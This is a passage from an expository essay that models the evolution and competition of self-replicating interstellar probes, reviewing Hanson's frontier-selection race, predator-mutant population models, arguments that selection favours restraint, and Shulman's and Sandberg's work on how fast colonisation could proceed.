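| Each mutant eats at most 0.4 originals per unit of time | grow at 0.96 | about 7 per cent of the total |

With the mutation rate *B* at 0.01, one original in a hundred turns into a predator in every unit of time, an extremely high failure rate for a machine with any error correction. Lowering *B* delays the takeover in the equations but doesn't prevent it, because they let even a millionth of a mutant multiply. Real mutants come in whole numbers, and if predatory mutations were rare enough, the whole expansion would most likely produce none. The model therefore shows what happens once a viable predator exists and can reach its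 prey, but whether one would ever appear depends on the error correction.

### Putting the pursuit into the model

Wiley's argument accounts for space but omits population dynamics, which the 2022 model includes without representing space. In unoccupied territory, the originals multiply faster than the mutants (0.99 versus 0.75), and no mutants prey on them until some arrive or appear among them. If the two approaches were combined, the originals would probably grow in number for a while at each newly settled star, as they do in the first three time units of the model, and then disappear as the mutants took over. By then some of their offspring would have left for the next star.

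If so, the originals would survive as a moving band at the frontier, with only mutants behind them. That would make Wiley right that the predators do not stop the exploration, and Chen, Ni and Ong right about the regions behind the frontier. The band would last until the expansion ran out of new stars, unless predators reached the frontier and killed the leading probes before they launched, as the faster predators in the example above might.

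A model that could settle the matter would have to place the stars at real distances and give probes a finite speed, so that a predator could attack only prey in its own system. It would also need a finite stock of raw material at each star, since predation is most advantageous when loose metal has run out, and a separate replication time for probes that feed on other probes. It would have to count predators and prey in whole numbers, take its mutation rate from a stated scheme for protecting the blueprint, and give prey some defence.

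Further evolution would be the hardest thing to include in a model. Mutants would mutate too, and so would the original probes if their error correction was weak enough to produce predators. Once predators were common, prey that could hide or fight would leave more descendants. The 2022 model has just two types of probe with fixed properties, but an ecology of probes, as Chyba and Hand described it, would keep changing. Chyba and Hand's doubt about choosing the numbers still holds, because each published result depends on values that nobody can measure.

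### Should mutants stop replicating?

Chen, Ni and Ong conclude that designers should not program a probe to stop replicating once it has mutated so far that it no longer recognises the original probes as "self". They admit that this is somewhat counter-intuitive, and it does seem sensible to stop badly mutated copies from reproducing.

Under a rule that forbids mutants from building copies from raw material, their *A* is zero, but they can still eat originals and build copies from the remains. They then depend on the originals for food and permanently keep the originals' numbers down. The rule is meant to contain the mutants, but it limits the whole expansion. The two populations together settle at about four, whereas without the rule the total grows without limit.

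A stricter rule could forbid mutants to build copies from any source. In the equations this means setting *d* to zero as well. But the originals then settle at about 40 and the mutants at about two, because the mutants keep destroying originals while mutation replaces the mutants that wear out. To work, the rule has to stop mutants from attacking as well as reproducing. If mutants shut down completely, the originals would lose only the 1 per cent that mutate and would grow at 0.99.

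So the advice is sound against a rule that only switches off ordinary replication. It does not apply to a real self-destruct mechanism, or to a checksum or encryption scheme that prevents the mutant from starting up. But the mutation that creates a predator may also disable the self-destruct program, and a probe that fails to recognise its relatives may also fail to recognise itself as a mutant. A rule that depends on self-recognition is therefore least reliable in predatory mutants.

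The advice also assumes that the designers want as many probes as possible. Designers who cared more about what the probes did might prefer four probes, two of which still followed their instructions, to a Galaxy full of probes that no longer did.

### The same number of probes, a different lineage

The debate about predators often merges the question of how many probes there should be with the question of their ancestry, and the models bear on both. The Fermi paradox concerns only the number of probes and whether any should have reached the Solar System, so a mutant in the asteroid belt would matter as much as an original. In both Forgan's simulations and the 2022 model, predators need not make probes scarce, and Wiley reached the same conclusion without equations.

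The builders would care what became of the lineage. A mutant that preys on its ancestors carries most of their blueprint, but selection would not preserve its mission instructions, which play no part in reproduction. The equations model only what a probe consumes and how fast it multiplies, not whether it keeps those instructions. Mutants might go on sending reports for thousands of generations, but nothing in the process would prevent a later mutation from ending the reports. Goal drift, a lasting change in what a system aims at, could have the same result without predation.

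The total number of probes in the Galaxy would barely show that mutants had replaced the originals. If a population of 1 in the equations means one probe, and the Galaxy's size doesn't limit growth, a population without mutants would grow from one probe to 100 billion in about 25 units of time. With mutants and the published values, the total reaches 100 billion after about 35 units, and by then all the probes are mutants.

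## Selection for the fastest expansion

One lineage of probes can displace another by reaching empty stars first, without attacking it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out how such a race would end. He took the idea from a remark by Carl Feynman that selection might eventually determine how colonists behave at the edge of an expanding civilisation.

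Hanson thought astronomers had been relying on hunches about alien societies. Some expected life to fill every available place, and others expected advanced civilisations to outgrow the urge to expand. Hanson let the colonists in his model choose from a wide range of strategies and asked which ones would remain at the frontier, the moving outer edge of the colonised region, after a very long time. He called a colonising vessel a "seed" and a place where it can grow, such as a star system, an "oasis".

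### What the argument assumes

Hanson's conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Colonists' values vary, or can mutate.
2. Colonies are independent enough to act on their own values.
3. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land takes the place.
4. The expansion has gone on long enough, without running into another one, for selection to settle how colonists at the frontier behave.

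The first premise requires either variety or mutation. Error-correcting codes could prevent every mutation, but selection could still act on differences that existed at launch. If two factions send out probes with different instructions, perfect copying preserves the difference, and the faster lineage gains on the slower one in every generation. Selection would have no differences to act on only if all the probes carried the same blueprint and copied it without error.

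Billy Brown (2000), in *RE: Kardeshev is pre-Spike thinking*, a post to an online discussion, claimed that replicators would come to dominate a population even if 99.999999999 per cent of it had chosen not to replicate. One replicator in 100 billion would need only about 37 doublings to equal the rest. Brown was answering the objection that replicators would have to keep their desire to replicate and meet no constraints. He replied that the only requirement is that natural selection be possible. But selection can favour the desire to replicate only if it is heritable, so the objection still holds if the desire fades from one generation to the next.

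Hanson defended the third premise by saying he found it hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against seeds already flying towards it at a large fraction of the speed of light.

He also assumed that technology no longer improves, since otherwise better seeds launched later could overtake the leaders. He thought this plausible once physics is well understood and engineers have explored most possible designs. To keep the mathematics manageable, he gave all colonies the same preferences. The equations therefore describe how colonists behave after selection is complete, but not how long selection takes.

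### The frontier condition

Hanson measured a colony's success by *G*, the number of its seeds that reach the next stop:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the amount of resources the colony has left for seeds after it has grown at its oasis for a time *s* and built its launch equipment. *C* is the amount needed to make one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. A colony that can make 100 seeds and loses nine out of ten has a *G* of 10.

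All the oases ahead of the frontier are empty, so every surviving seed there can found a colony. The lineage advances a distance *x*, the length of one flight, in the time *T* between landings, which includes growth and flight. Hanson's frontier condition is that colonists at the leading edge use the strategy that maximizes *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

Suppose a colony's resources grow tenfold every century and it launches 100 seeds after 200 years. They fly 50 light years at half the speed of light (0.5c), and ten survive. Each generation takes 300 years, so the lineage advances at 0.167c. A rival that waits only 110 years can launch about 12.6 seeds, of which 1.26 survive on average, but its generations take 210 years and it advances at 0.238c. After 15 generations the rival has advanced 750 light years and has about 32 times as many frontier colonies as it started with. The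 first lineage is about 225 light years behind and will find the best oases already occupied.

A third lineage could overtake the second by waiting 105 years. As long as *G* is above 1, a colony can give up some surplus seeds to launch earlier or fly farther and still maintain its numbers. The process stops when *G* reaches 1, which in this example means a wait of 100 years and a speed of 0.25c. Lineages that expand more slowly may have many descendants, but none of them will be at the frontier.

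With only one surviving seed per colony, any particular line of colonies would sooner or later end through bad luck, and colonies slightly behind it would have to fill the gap. The condition therefore describes a broad front with many lineages, and it treats that front as flat. A spherical front that grows from 10,000 to 10,693 light years in radius gains about 14 per cent in surface area, so colonies there would need a *G* of about 1.14 to keep it equally crowded.

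### The wave speed

The wave speed, written *w*, is the average speed of the frontier, counting both flight and the time spent growing at each stop. It has a simple formula if growth and losses happen at constant rates. Measure a colony's resources in seeds, starting with the one that landed, and let them grow at a rate *g* per year. Let seeds in flight fail at a rate *m* per light year. After *s* years the colony can launch e^(*gs*) seeds, and a share e^(−*mx*) of them survive a flight of *x* light years, so:

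*G* = e^(*gs* − *mx*)

At the frontier *G* is 1, which requires *gs* = *mx*. The colony therefore waits *s* = *mx*/*g* years before it launches. If its seeds fly at speed *v*, the time from one landing to the next is:

*T* = *x*/*v* + *mx*/*g*

Dividing by *x* gives the number of years the frontier takes to advance one light year, which is 1/*w*:

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *m*/*g*

Seeds that fly at 0.5c take 2 years to cross each light year. If the loss rate is 0.001 per light year and the growth rate is 0.01 per year, regrowing the lost seeds adds 0.001/0.01, or 0.1 years per light year. The total is 2.1 years per light year, so the wave speed is 1/2.1, or 0.476c.

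| Seed speed *v* | Loss rate *m* per light year | Growth rate *g* per year | Wave speed *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.476c |
| 0.5c | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.488c |
| 0.5c | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.333c |
| 0.5c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.333c |
| 0.8c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.444c |

The frontier always moves more slowly than the seeds, and faster seeds do not always give a faster frontier. If flying at 0.8c instead of 0.5c raised losses tenfold, the frontier would slow from 0.476c to 0.444c.

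Flight length cancels out of the formula only because the formula allows fractions of a seed. A colony that launches two seeds and loses one needs 69 years to double its resources at 1 per cent a year, and it can send the seeds 693 light years, the distance at which half of them fail. Growth and a flight of 1,386 years together take 1,456 years, so the expansion speed is again 0.476c.

Any fixed delay at each stop favours long flights. If growth began only 100 years after each landing, flights of 693 light years would give a wave speed of 0.446c, and flights of 69 light years only 0.282c. With a constant loss rate, a seed that found the stars ahead crowded would always do better to fly on, and no seed would ever land. Hanson called that result nonsensical. In his full model the loss rate rises during the flight, as it would if seeds wore out, and seeds land while it is rising.

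The formula also gives the delay caused by any activity that does not speed up expansion. At 1 per cent growth, a lineage that uses a tenth of its resources for surveys and reports to its makers needs another 10.5 years at each stop to make up the difference. With a generation of 1,456 years, that slows it by 0.7 per cent, leaving it about 720 light years, or roughly one flight, behind rivals that have crossed 100,000 light years. Expansion speed would then matter more at the frontier than the anthropological and astronomical questions that motivated the probes. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, who write on the long-term future, have questioned whether selection has enough room and time to act on differences this small.

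### Life at the frontier and behind it

A frontier colony grows enormously and may launch anywhere from ten seeds to ten trillion, but on average only one survives to found another colony. Similarly, a plant may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor.

Such heavy losses make tough seeds very valuable. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the flight. Halving the loss per light year raises the odds to one in a million, because the new survival rate is the square root of the old one. Halving the loss again raises the odds to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore benefit from making seeds twice as tough, even if each one took up to a million times the resources.

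Hanson overstated a related result about how tough a designer should make seeds. His equation implies that the last 1 per cent cut in the loss rate should raise a seed's cost by a percentage at least as large as the natural logarithm of the number of seeds launched per survivor, but he gave the percentage as the number itself. With a trillion seeds per survivor, the logarithm gives an increase of about 28 per cent, which is still very large for a 1 per cent improvement.

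Small delays and accidents push most lineages off the leading edge. Other colonists then reach some of the oases first, so a colony has to deliver more seeds to win one. If half the suitable stars are occupied and seeds cannot tell which, a colony needs an average of two surviving seeds for each new settlement. At 1 per cent annual growth, it has to wait another 69 years before launching. Later generations therefore stay longer at each stop, send more seeds, settle for poorer oases and fall farther behind.

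Better telescopes help. Hanson let *P* be the share of oases with owners, *Q* the chance that a seed lands at an empty one, and *ε* the chance that an occupied oasis looks empty divided by the chance that an empty one does:

(1 − *Q*)/*Q* = *ε* × *P*/(1 − *P*)

If nine oases in ten are occupied and seeds pick their targets at random, *ε* is 1 and *Q* is 10 per cent. Reducing *ε* to 0.1 raises *Q* to about 53 per cent. The scarcer the empty oases, the more resources colonists should devote to finding them. Some oases will still stay empty, because a colony that can launch at most 1,000 seeds gains nothing by launching them once fewer than one landing in 1,000 would succeed.

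Hanson expected the stragglers to hurry, because they inherit the preferences that selection favored at the frontier and so value a new colony by its position relative to the leading edge. On the figures above, they value a landing at the frontier 1,000 years from now, 476 light years farther out, as much as one at the frontier today. They value a slow project far behind the frontier much less. If a mass launch leaves an oasis with poorer growth, whoever remains there wants to leave as soon as possible.

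In the model, the same preferences make colonists wait to launch their first seeds until growth at home is slowing, because before then, waiting a little longer yields enough extra seeds to make up for the delay. Hanson suggested that if our descendants had such preferences, they would not leave the Solar System in earnest until its economic growth, which has sped up over history, began to slow.

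### What burns

The commons in Hanson's title are the empty, unowned oases, and the burning is the race to use up whatever supports rapid growth. He compared the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The kindling might be loose metal on an asteroid, while the trunks would be resources with slow returns, such as the mass of a star. Sagan and Newman feared a worse outcome, in which mutant probes would consume everything.

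Hanson used the idea of a wave of colonists to explain why the sky looks untouched. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light, so none of them has a vast array of collectors around it. If colonists near the frontier care only about speed, they would not build such arrays, because recovering the resources used in construction takes too long. A wave could therefore have passed through this part of the Galaxy long ago and missed the Solar System.

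If the idea is right, astronomers should eventually see a wall of activity at the distance the frontier has reached, and they should find fewer resources suited to rapid growth than natural processes would have left. In the abstract of a March 1998 draft, Hanson also predicted large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds. Nobody has found any of these. The Solar System's asteroids still contain ready-made nickel-iron, which a fast-expanding probe would take first, so on Hanson's account the Solar System must be one of the few oases that every seed missed.

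### What Hanson left out

Hanson thought his most serious omission was slower waves. Colonists with other preferences, either from the same home world or from mutants within the first wave, might follow behind and use what the leaders had left. He pointed out that a wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the first one's speed would have reached less than half its volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. This limits slower waves only while the first is still spreading through open space. In a galaxy 100,000 light years across, a wave at 0.476c would finish in about 210,000 years, and one at half that speed would finish only 210,000 years later. That delay is negligible next to the age of the Galaxy, so slower waves have had ample time to use up what the first wave left.

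He also left out property rights and other kinds of coordination among colonies, which could slow or prevent the race. He assumed that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, although selection would no longer reward speed in the same way once they had lost contact with the frontier. He listed drift in these colonists' preferences as a subject for later work.

An earlier paper, *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (Bainbridge, 1984), simulated interstellar colonisation using a theory of social behaviour. The model included cultural drift, defined as random change in matters of little practical value to a society's members. The simulated civilisations became highly irregular in shape, left habitable worlds near home empty, and spread more slowly than models without drift had predicted. Bainbridge concluded that there could be many civilisations of limited size.

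Hanson cited the same simulation as evidence that selection effects can appear even over fairly short interstellar distances. The two readings are compatible because drift slows the whole population, while selection determines which part of it is at the frontier. Suppose each expanding colony founds three others, and half of all new colonies drift into staying at home. Each expanding colony then has an average of 1.5 expanding successors, so the expansion continues with gaps in it, and every colony at its edge descends from an unbroken line of colonies that kept going. If each founds only two, the average is one and the expansion will eventually die out.

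### The hardscrapple frontier

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about life a million years from now. He forecast that the winners at the frontier would be "hardscrapple" colonists, who spend almost nothing on luxuries, grow as fast as they can, and ignore the long-term consequences for the oases they leave. He did not recommend this outcome. He estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

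Hanson listed three requirements for an evolutionary analysis to work: enough variety of personalities, enough generations, and enough stability of personality between generations. A probe with a well-protected blueprint meets the stability requirement better than any human settler could. He also distinguished colonists with fixed habits from colonists with a fixed goal. Probes that inherit a habit, such as launching 100 years after landing, would be well adapted on average but respond badly to crowding or unusual regions of space. Probes that inherit the goal of leading the race could calculate the best strategy for each situation. He thought one or two such colonists at the start might be enough, given many generations of competition.

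Some of his conclusions changed when he looked more closely at those who fall behind. Because random setbacks can sometimes be reversed, stragglers would gamble on very fast or untested seeds that had a small chance of returning them to the front. Groups of related colonies might cooperate by avoiding one another's targets and keeping outsiders away, and the better groups would gradually gain a larger share of the frontier. He mentioned parasites and predators but considered such a complex ecology beyond the scope of the chapter. He also assumed that a moderately developed oasis could defend itself against invading seeds with far fewer resources than an attack would require. That assumption conflicts with the models of predator probes, in which mutants take originals apart unopposed.

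The largest change concerns the region behind the frontier, which Hanson had expected in 1998 to be nearly deserted. In the later chapter he noted that a lineage could still compete at the front while diverting a tiny share of its resources to colonists who stay put, because selection against such a small diversion is weak. Even if only a few oases kept permanent residents, those residents could launch their own seeds and soon fill the neighbourhood.

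Early residents would also be very hard to dislodge, so the character of a long-settled region would depend on which frontier colonists happened to leave people behind and what those people were like. Hanson called these choices somewhat arbitrary. The race would determine how probes at the front behave, but selection would have little effect on probes' goals in most of the settled Galaxy. This also weakens the 1998 explanation of the quiet sky. Hanson wondered whether the explanation might still hold if there were powerful weapons and hidden oases, but did not argue that it would.

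### The claim that selection favours restraint

Several astronomers had used natural selection to reach the opposite conclusion. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984, in a passage quoted by Hanson, that every civilisation eventually reaches the limits of its own planetary system. Those that replace material growth with other goals survive, he argued, and the Galaxy fills with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Papagiannis (1988), in *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations*, added that a civilisation could last one to ten million years only if its use of matter and energy hardly grew, because shipping resources between stars is unrealistic.

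Papagiannis's argument shows why long-settled systems must stop growing. At 1 per cent a year, demand multiplies by more than 10^43 in 10,000 years, which no planetary system could supply. But the argument does not settle whether these systems also stop launching seeds. A seed does not need to bring anything back, so a civilisation with a fixed budget at home can still launch one that grows on the resources of another star.

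In *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) argued that emigration cannot relieve population pressure for long. At their example rate of 2 per cent a year, a population multiplies by about 500 million in 1,000 years, but even colonists travelling at the speed of light could reach only about 17 million stars in that time. Newman and Sagan concluded that every lasting society must control its population strictly, and called zero population growth "an essential ethic" of any society able to colonise other systems.

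Hanson's frontier also has no net growth, but there the reason is that nearly all of a colony's seeds die on the way, so each colony leaves one successor on average. The limit on exponential growth that Newman and Sagan identified is real, but it can result from deaths as well as from ethics.

Newman and Sagan also argued that immortality could lead to restraint. A society that had abolished ageing would have to limit births severely, and its members would have the most to lose from a dangerous voyage. If a taste for safety is heritable, they reasoned, selection would remove people without a deep passion for long life and leave a civilisation committed to stasis. This argument assumes that people with and without that passion reproduce at the same rate. The assumption fails if risk-takers can reach empty stars and multiply there, because their descendants would populate the frontier even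 as their traits disappeared from the home population.

In 1983, replying to Tipler, Sagan and Newman argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons. The survivors, they reasoned, must have learned to live with others in mutual respect, and are the least likely to become galactic imperialists. Such a filter would remove belligerent societies, but a society need not be belligerent to settle an empty system. Sagan and Newman also required this adaptation to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual. A single exception with working probes would be enough to start Hanson's race.

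*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calls this weakness the monocultural fallacy, the assumption that a whole civilisation shares one set of habits. It says that many sustainability arguments against Hart commit this fallacy, and puts the longest plausible time for colonising the Galaxy at under a billion years.

### A slow front as an assumption

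Newman and Sagan also had a mathematical argument. They treated colonisation as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water, and adapted equations that biologists had used for muskrats spreading across central Europe after 1905. Each colony's population grows until it reaches a ceiling, and crowded colonies near the edge send out emigrants. In one version, the front moves at:

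speed = 0.71 × √(*D* × *γ*)

Here *γ* is the population's growth rate and *D* measures how readily it spreads. In three dimensions, *D* equals the share of people who emigrate each year times the square of the distance between habitable systems, divided by six.

Newman and Sagan collected historical rates, including an emigration rate of about 0.0003 a year from the European settlement of North America in the eighteenth century, and a growth rate of 0.0006 a year from the world's population before 1750. At these rates, with systems 5 light years apart, the front would advance one light year about every 1,630 years and cross the Galaxy in about 163 million years, compared with 210,000 years for Hanson's example wave. Newman and Sagan found that even faster-than-light ships would make little difference, because the wait between expeditions determines the speed of expansion. They calculated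 that the nearest independent civilisation could have reached the Earth only if it had been expanding for 30 million years, or for 13 billion years with no population growth.

Newman and Sagan's front is slow because they assumed the same low rates for every colony, and their model has no mechanism that would keep colonies from diverging. Under their formula, a colony with four times the emigration rate spreads twice as fast. If a few colonies differed in this way and passed the difference on, their descendants would form a faster front and take the empty systems first. Hanson objected to models of this type because they build the colonists' behaviour into the equations.

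### Early haste and later restraint

The two kinds of selection may act at different stages of the same expansion. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, borrowed a distinction from ecology. Organisms with an *r*-strategy reproduce quickly at the expense of everything else, while those with a *K*-strategy conserve their surroundings and reproduce sparingly. (*r* stands for the rate of reproduction and *K* for the capacity of the environment.) He expected colonists to use the *r*-strategy when they reached an empty system and to switch to the *K*-strategy after living there for some time, when they would launch only a few probes.

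The Pacific island of Tikopia is an example of restraint that came after expansion. *Sustainability*, a paper on the slow colonisation of the Galaxy, describes how the islanders replaced the natural ecosystem with one they had designed, and got rid of their valued pigs because the animals damaged gardens and ate food that people could eat. The society has lasted on a small island despite regular cyclones. But its founders had crossed open sea in canoes to find new land.

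In Tipler's version, a single lineage changes its behaviour as its surroundings fill up. This behaviour would be easy to write into a blueprint and requires no selection between lineages. Papagiannis expected expansive civilisations to die out and restrained ones to remain. Both processes could occur behind the frontier. A colony that exhausts its system in 1,000 years leaves it empty, and a careful neighbour that lasts a million years and launches one seed every 10,000 years has many chances to occupy it. Hanson's slower second waves might consist of such patient colonists.

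Separating the stages resolves only part of the disagreement. Papagiannis, Sagan and Newman proposed restraint to explain why nobody has colonised the Earth, which requires it to act before any expansion begins. If it acts only after the Galaxy's stars have been colonised, the eventual inhabitants could be cautious and long-lived, but their ancestors would have arrived in the race that Hanson described.

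## Is there enough room and time for selection to act?

In Hanson's race, selection determines how colonists at the frontier behave only after a very long period of expansion. In 2012 Carl Shulman examined whether the universe allows that much expansion by imagining a contest between two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead good lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well, because they could behave like Locusts until they had settled the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start creating good lives.

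It is still an open question whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed it in July 2025 in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*.

### The weight of an instruction

Shulman expected a probe's artificial intelligence, star catalogues and technical library to take up many exabytes. Instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that, and could be as short as an order to obey messages sent later from behind the frontier. Data would also be a small part of a craft that carries engines, shielding and a factory, so he guessed that the instructions would slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Uneven gaps between stars and collisions with meteorites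 would affect the probes' progress far more.

The trillionth is a guess, but the constant-growth model behind the wave-speed formula allows a rough check. Suppose the instructions made each seed take a billionth more resources to build. A colony growing at 1 per cent a year would make up the difference in about three seconds. With hops of 100 light years, a journey of 10 billion light years has 100 million stops, so the delays add up to ten years and leave the Eudaimonians about 5 light years behind. That is roughly 500 times Shulman's figure but still tiny over such a distance.

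### The cost of holding something back

Shulman's Eudaimonians lose so little because they put no resources into their own goals during the race. A colony that set aside half its resources for good lives would have to wait for the other half to double before it could launch as many seeds as a Locust colony. That takes ln 2/*g* years, where *g* is the growth rate, or 69 years at 1 per cent.

The wait is the same however far the seeds then fly, so it slows the wave less when hops are long. If seeds travel at half the speed of light and are lost at a rate of 0.001 per light year, the frontier takes 2.1 years to advance one light year. A hop of 100 light years therefore takes 210 years without the wait and 279 with it, which slows the wave by about 25 per cent. A hop of 10,000 light years takes 21,000 years, and the same wait slows the wave by 0.3 per cent.

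| Share of resources withheld | Extra wait per stop | Slowdown, 100-light-year hops | Slowdown, 1,000-light-year hops | Slowdown, 10,000-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 69 years | 25 per cent | 3.2 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10.5 years | 4.8 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 year | 0.5 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.005 per cent |

At that loss rate, only one seed in 22,000 survives a hop of 10,000 light years, so each colony has to grow for 1,000 years before it is likely to produce a successor.

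A small slowdown can still lose a lineage a lot of territory, because faster lineages spread sideways along the frontier as well as forward. Suppose every colony withholds half its resources except one mutant and its descendants, which withhold nothing. With hops of 100 light years, the mutant lineage travels 1.33 times as fast as the others. While the frontier advances one light year, the mutants can travel 1.33 light years diagonally, which by Pythagoras's theorem moves them 0.88 light years sideways. On an expanding sphere, the angle they spread in each direction, in radians, is 0.88 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the sphere's radius has grown.

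If the mutant appeared when the frontier was a hundredth of its final distance from home, its descendants would take over the whole frontier. With hops of 10,000 light years, they would end up with about 3.5 per cent of it. A mutant that dropped Shulman's instructions and so gained an advantage of one part in a trillion would take about one part in 100 billion of the frontier. The calculation treats the frontier as smooth and ignores chance, which would make the smallest advantage matter even less.

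### The edge of the reachable universe

Shulman conceded that any speed penalty would be too large if unclaimed resources were infinite. If the two groups started 10 light years apart and the Eudaimonians were slower by one part in a trillion, the Locusts would eventually enclose them in a sphere about 5 trillion light years in radius and take everything outside it.

No probe can travel that far. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies recede faster than anything can follow them. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report on how to settle the universe quickly, puts the limit for travel at the speed of light at about 15 billion light years in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion. Inside that limit, the boundary between the two civilisations would be almost flat, and the Eudaimonians would get about 49.9 per cent.

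That outcome depends heavily on the size of the penalty. On the same simple geometry, a penalty of one part in 1.5 billion would cut the Eudaimonian share to about an eighth. A penalty of 0.3 per cent, which results from withholding half on hops of 10,000 light years, would confine them to a region some 1,500 light years in radius. Random delays help the slower side when the penalty is small. If accidents shift each civilisation's arrival at a distant galaxy by thousands of years, a lag of a few light years will rarely determine who gets there first. Shulman's remark about noise therefore supports his conclusion better than the exact size of his guess does. Noise would not offset a 0.3 per cent penalty, which would leave a lineage tens of millions of light years behind by the end.

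The limit on distance also allows many generations if each hop is short. With hops of 100 light years, a lineage could go through 150 million generations before it reached the edge, far more than the million that Freitas thought significant evolution would need. With hops of 3 million light years, a typical distance between large galaxies, it would go through about 5,000.

### Patience, mutant goals and defence

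Hanson partly agreed with Shulman. He replied that a group which controlled a large share of the frontier at the start could control a large share of whatever remained unburned at the end. To do so, it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only once it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

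That answer deals with the waiting, because a machine doesn't get bored. But selection would not preserve the instruction to stop racing, or a probe's other mission instructions, because a lineage that lost them would travel just as well. A commenter raised a similar worry, asking what would happen if mutation produced probes at the frontier that no longer aimed at happiness and did better as a result. By Shulman's figures, the mutants would gain almost no speed, but the instruction would still survive only as long as it was copied accurately. Shulman relied on redundant copies and error-correcting codes to keep the copying accurate.

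The same commenter doubted that colonists could defend the systems they had taken without using up much of their resources. If they could not, every colony would have to put all it had into attack and defence just to survive, and the Eudaimonians would never reach the stage of creating good lives. The reply was that interstellar distances favour the owner. Defence might interfere with very slow plans, such as making a star's energy last for trillions of years to compute more efficiently in a colder universe, but an owner under threat could still use the energy quickly, though it would get less from it. Sandberg and two co-authors have argued that using resources too early could reduce what a civilisation gets out of them by a factor of 10^30.

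The commenter also asked why anyone would pay to launch probes with a benevolent goal when plain replicators would be easier to build. The reply was that the first launch requires mobilising enormous resources, and few people would support a plan to create Locusts. The commenter later admitted they had perhaps been too pessimistic.

### Launching straight to other galaxies

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed a form of expansion with very few stops. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light. Each probe would copy itself on arrival and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. Their estimates of the time needed to launch all the probes range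 from about six hours to 11,000 years.

In this scheme, almost any star in the reachable universe is two flights from home, and reaching it takes few generations of copying. If the number of probes in a galaxy doubled with each round of copying, a single arriving probe could supply 100 billion stars in 37 rounds. Sandberg contrasts this with Hanson's model, where short distances lead to many generations and give evolutionary pressure a chance to act.

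However, Sandberg counts roughly 10^22 stars within reach, which would mean 100 billion times as many replications as the 10^11 usually assumed for the Galaxy. In the example of an exabyte blueprint stored in seven copies, 10^22 replications would leave about 3 million errors instead of almost none. Stronger error-correcting codes could prevent these too.

Competition would also give racers reasons to make more stops. Sandberg considers two groups from the same solar system racing to a place 200 light years away. The group with 80 per cent of the resources launches at once and arrives after 240 years. The other group's probes can fly at only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if the weaker group first spreads through the neighbouring stars and collects their resources, it can launch a much faster probe and arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between about 7 and 40 years gathering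 resources. The stronger group could also have won this way, so rational racers on both sides would begin with short hops.

Stops also help on the longest journeys. A probe that coasts through an expanding universe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light years. If it stops every billion years to refuel and regain its speed, it can reach about 7.5 billion, and so has access to more than six times the volume. The gain in distance is 86 per cent at 0.5c, 60 per cent at 0.8c, and close to zero near the speed of light. Even the slower probes would need only dozens of stops, far fewer than in an expansion from star to star.

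*Relativistic Colonization* proposes that probes replicate without stopping, using matter they gather from the space they pass through. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, by contrast, a single probe reaches one star and its copies must then spread across the new galaxy. If a group of probes that had multiplied in flight arrived 10,000 years later, those copies would have covered only ten or twenty thousand light years of a galaxy 100,000 light years across, and the later group would take the rest. The essay also predicts a society of probes that live in flight, improve their engines as they go, and expel most of the matter they meet as exhaust. If so, selection would have many generations to act on.

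A commenter on the essay objected that a probe moving at nearly the speed of light would need a huge amount of energy to bring any matter it picks up to its own speed. The author agreed and suggested that probes might instead slow down occasionally to refuel, and would then compete mainly to stop as seldom as possible. In that case, probes would again depend on waypoints and go through few generations.

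### How much speed costs

Selection for speed would matter less if the race destroyed little. Shulman argued that burning resources gains the most early, when many descendant colonies are left to win. A Locust system behind the frontier might dismantle itself for a tiny chance of catching up, and clusters of galaxies might be turned into telescopes to gather information that speeds up the leaders by one part in a trillion. There is less reason for such sacrifices as empty galaxies run out. The Eudaimonians would have no motive to burn the last places they settled, and seven-eighths of the reachable matter lies more than halfway out, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

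Sandberg's *Space races* supplies the physics. A civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest completely into energy to launch them. Let *γ* be the factor by which motion multiplies a probe's energy, so that a probe of mass *m* needs (*γ* − 1)*mc*² to reach its speed. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives:

*γ* = 1/*f* and *v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

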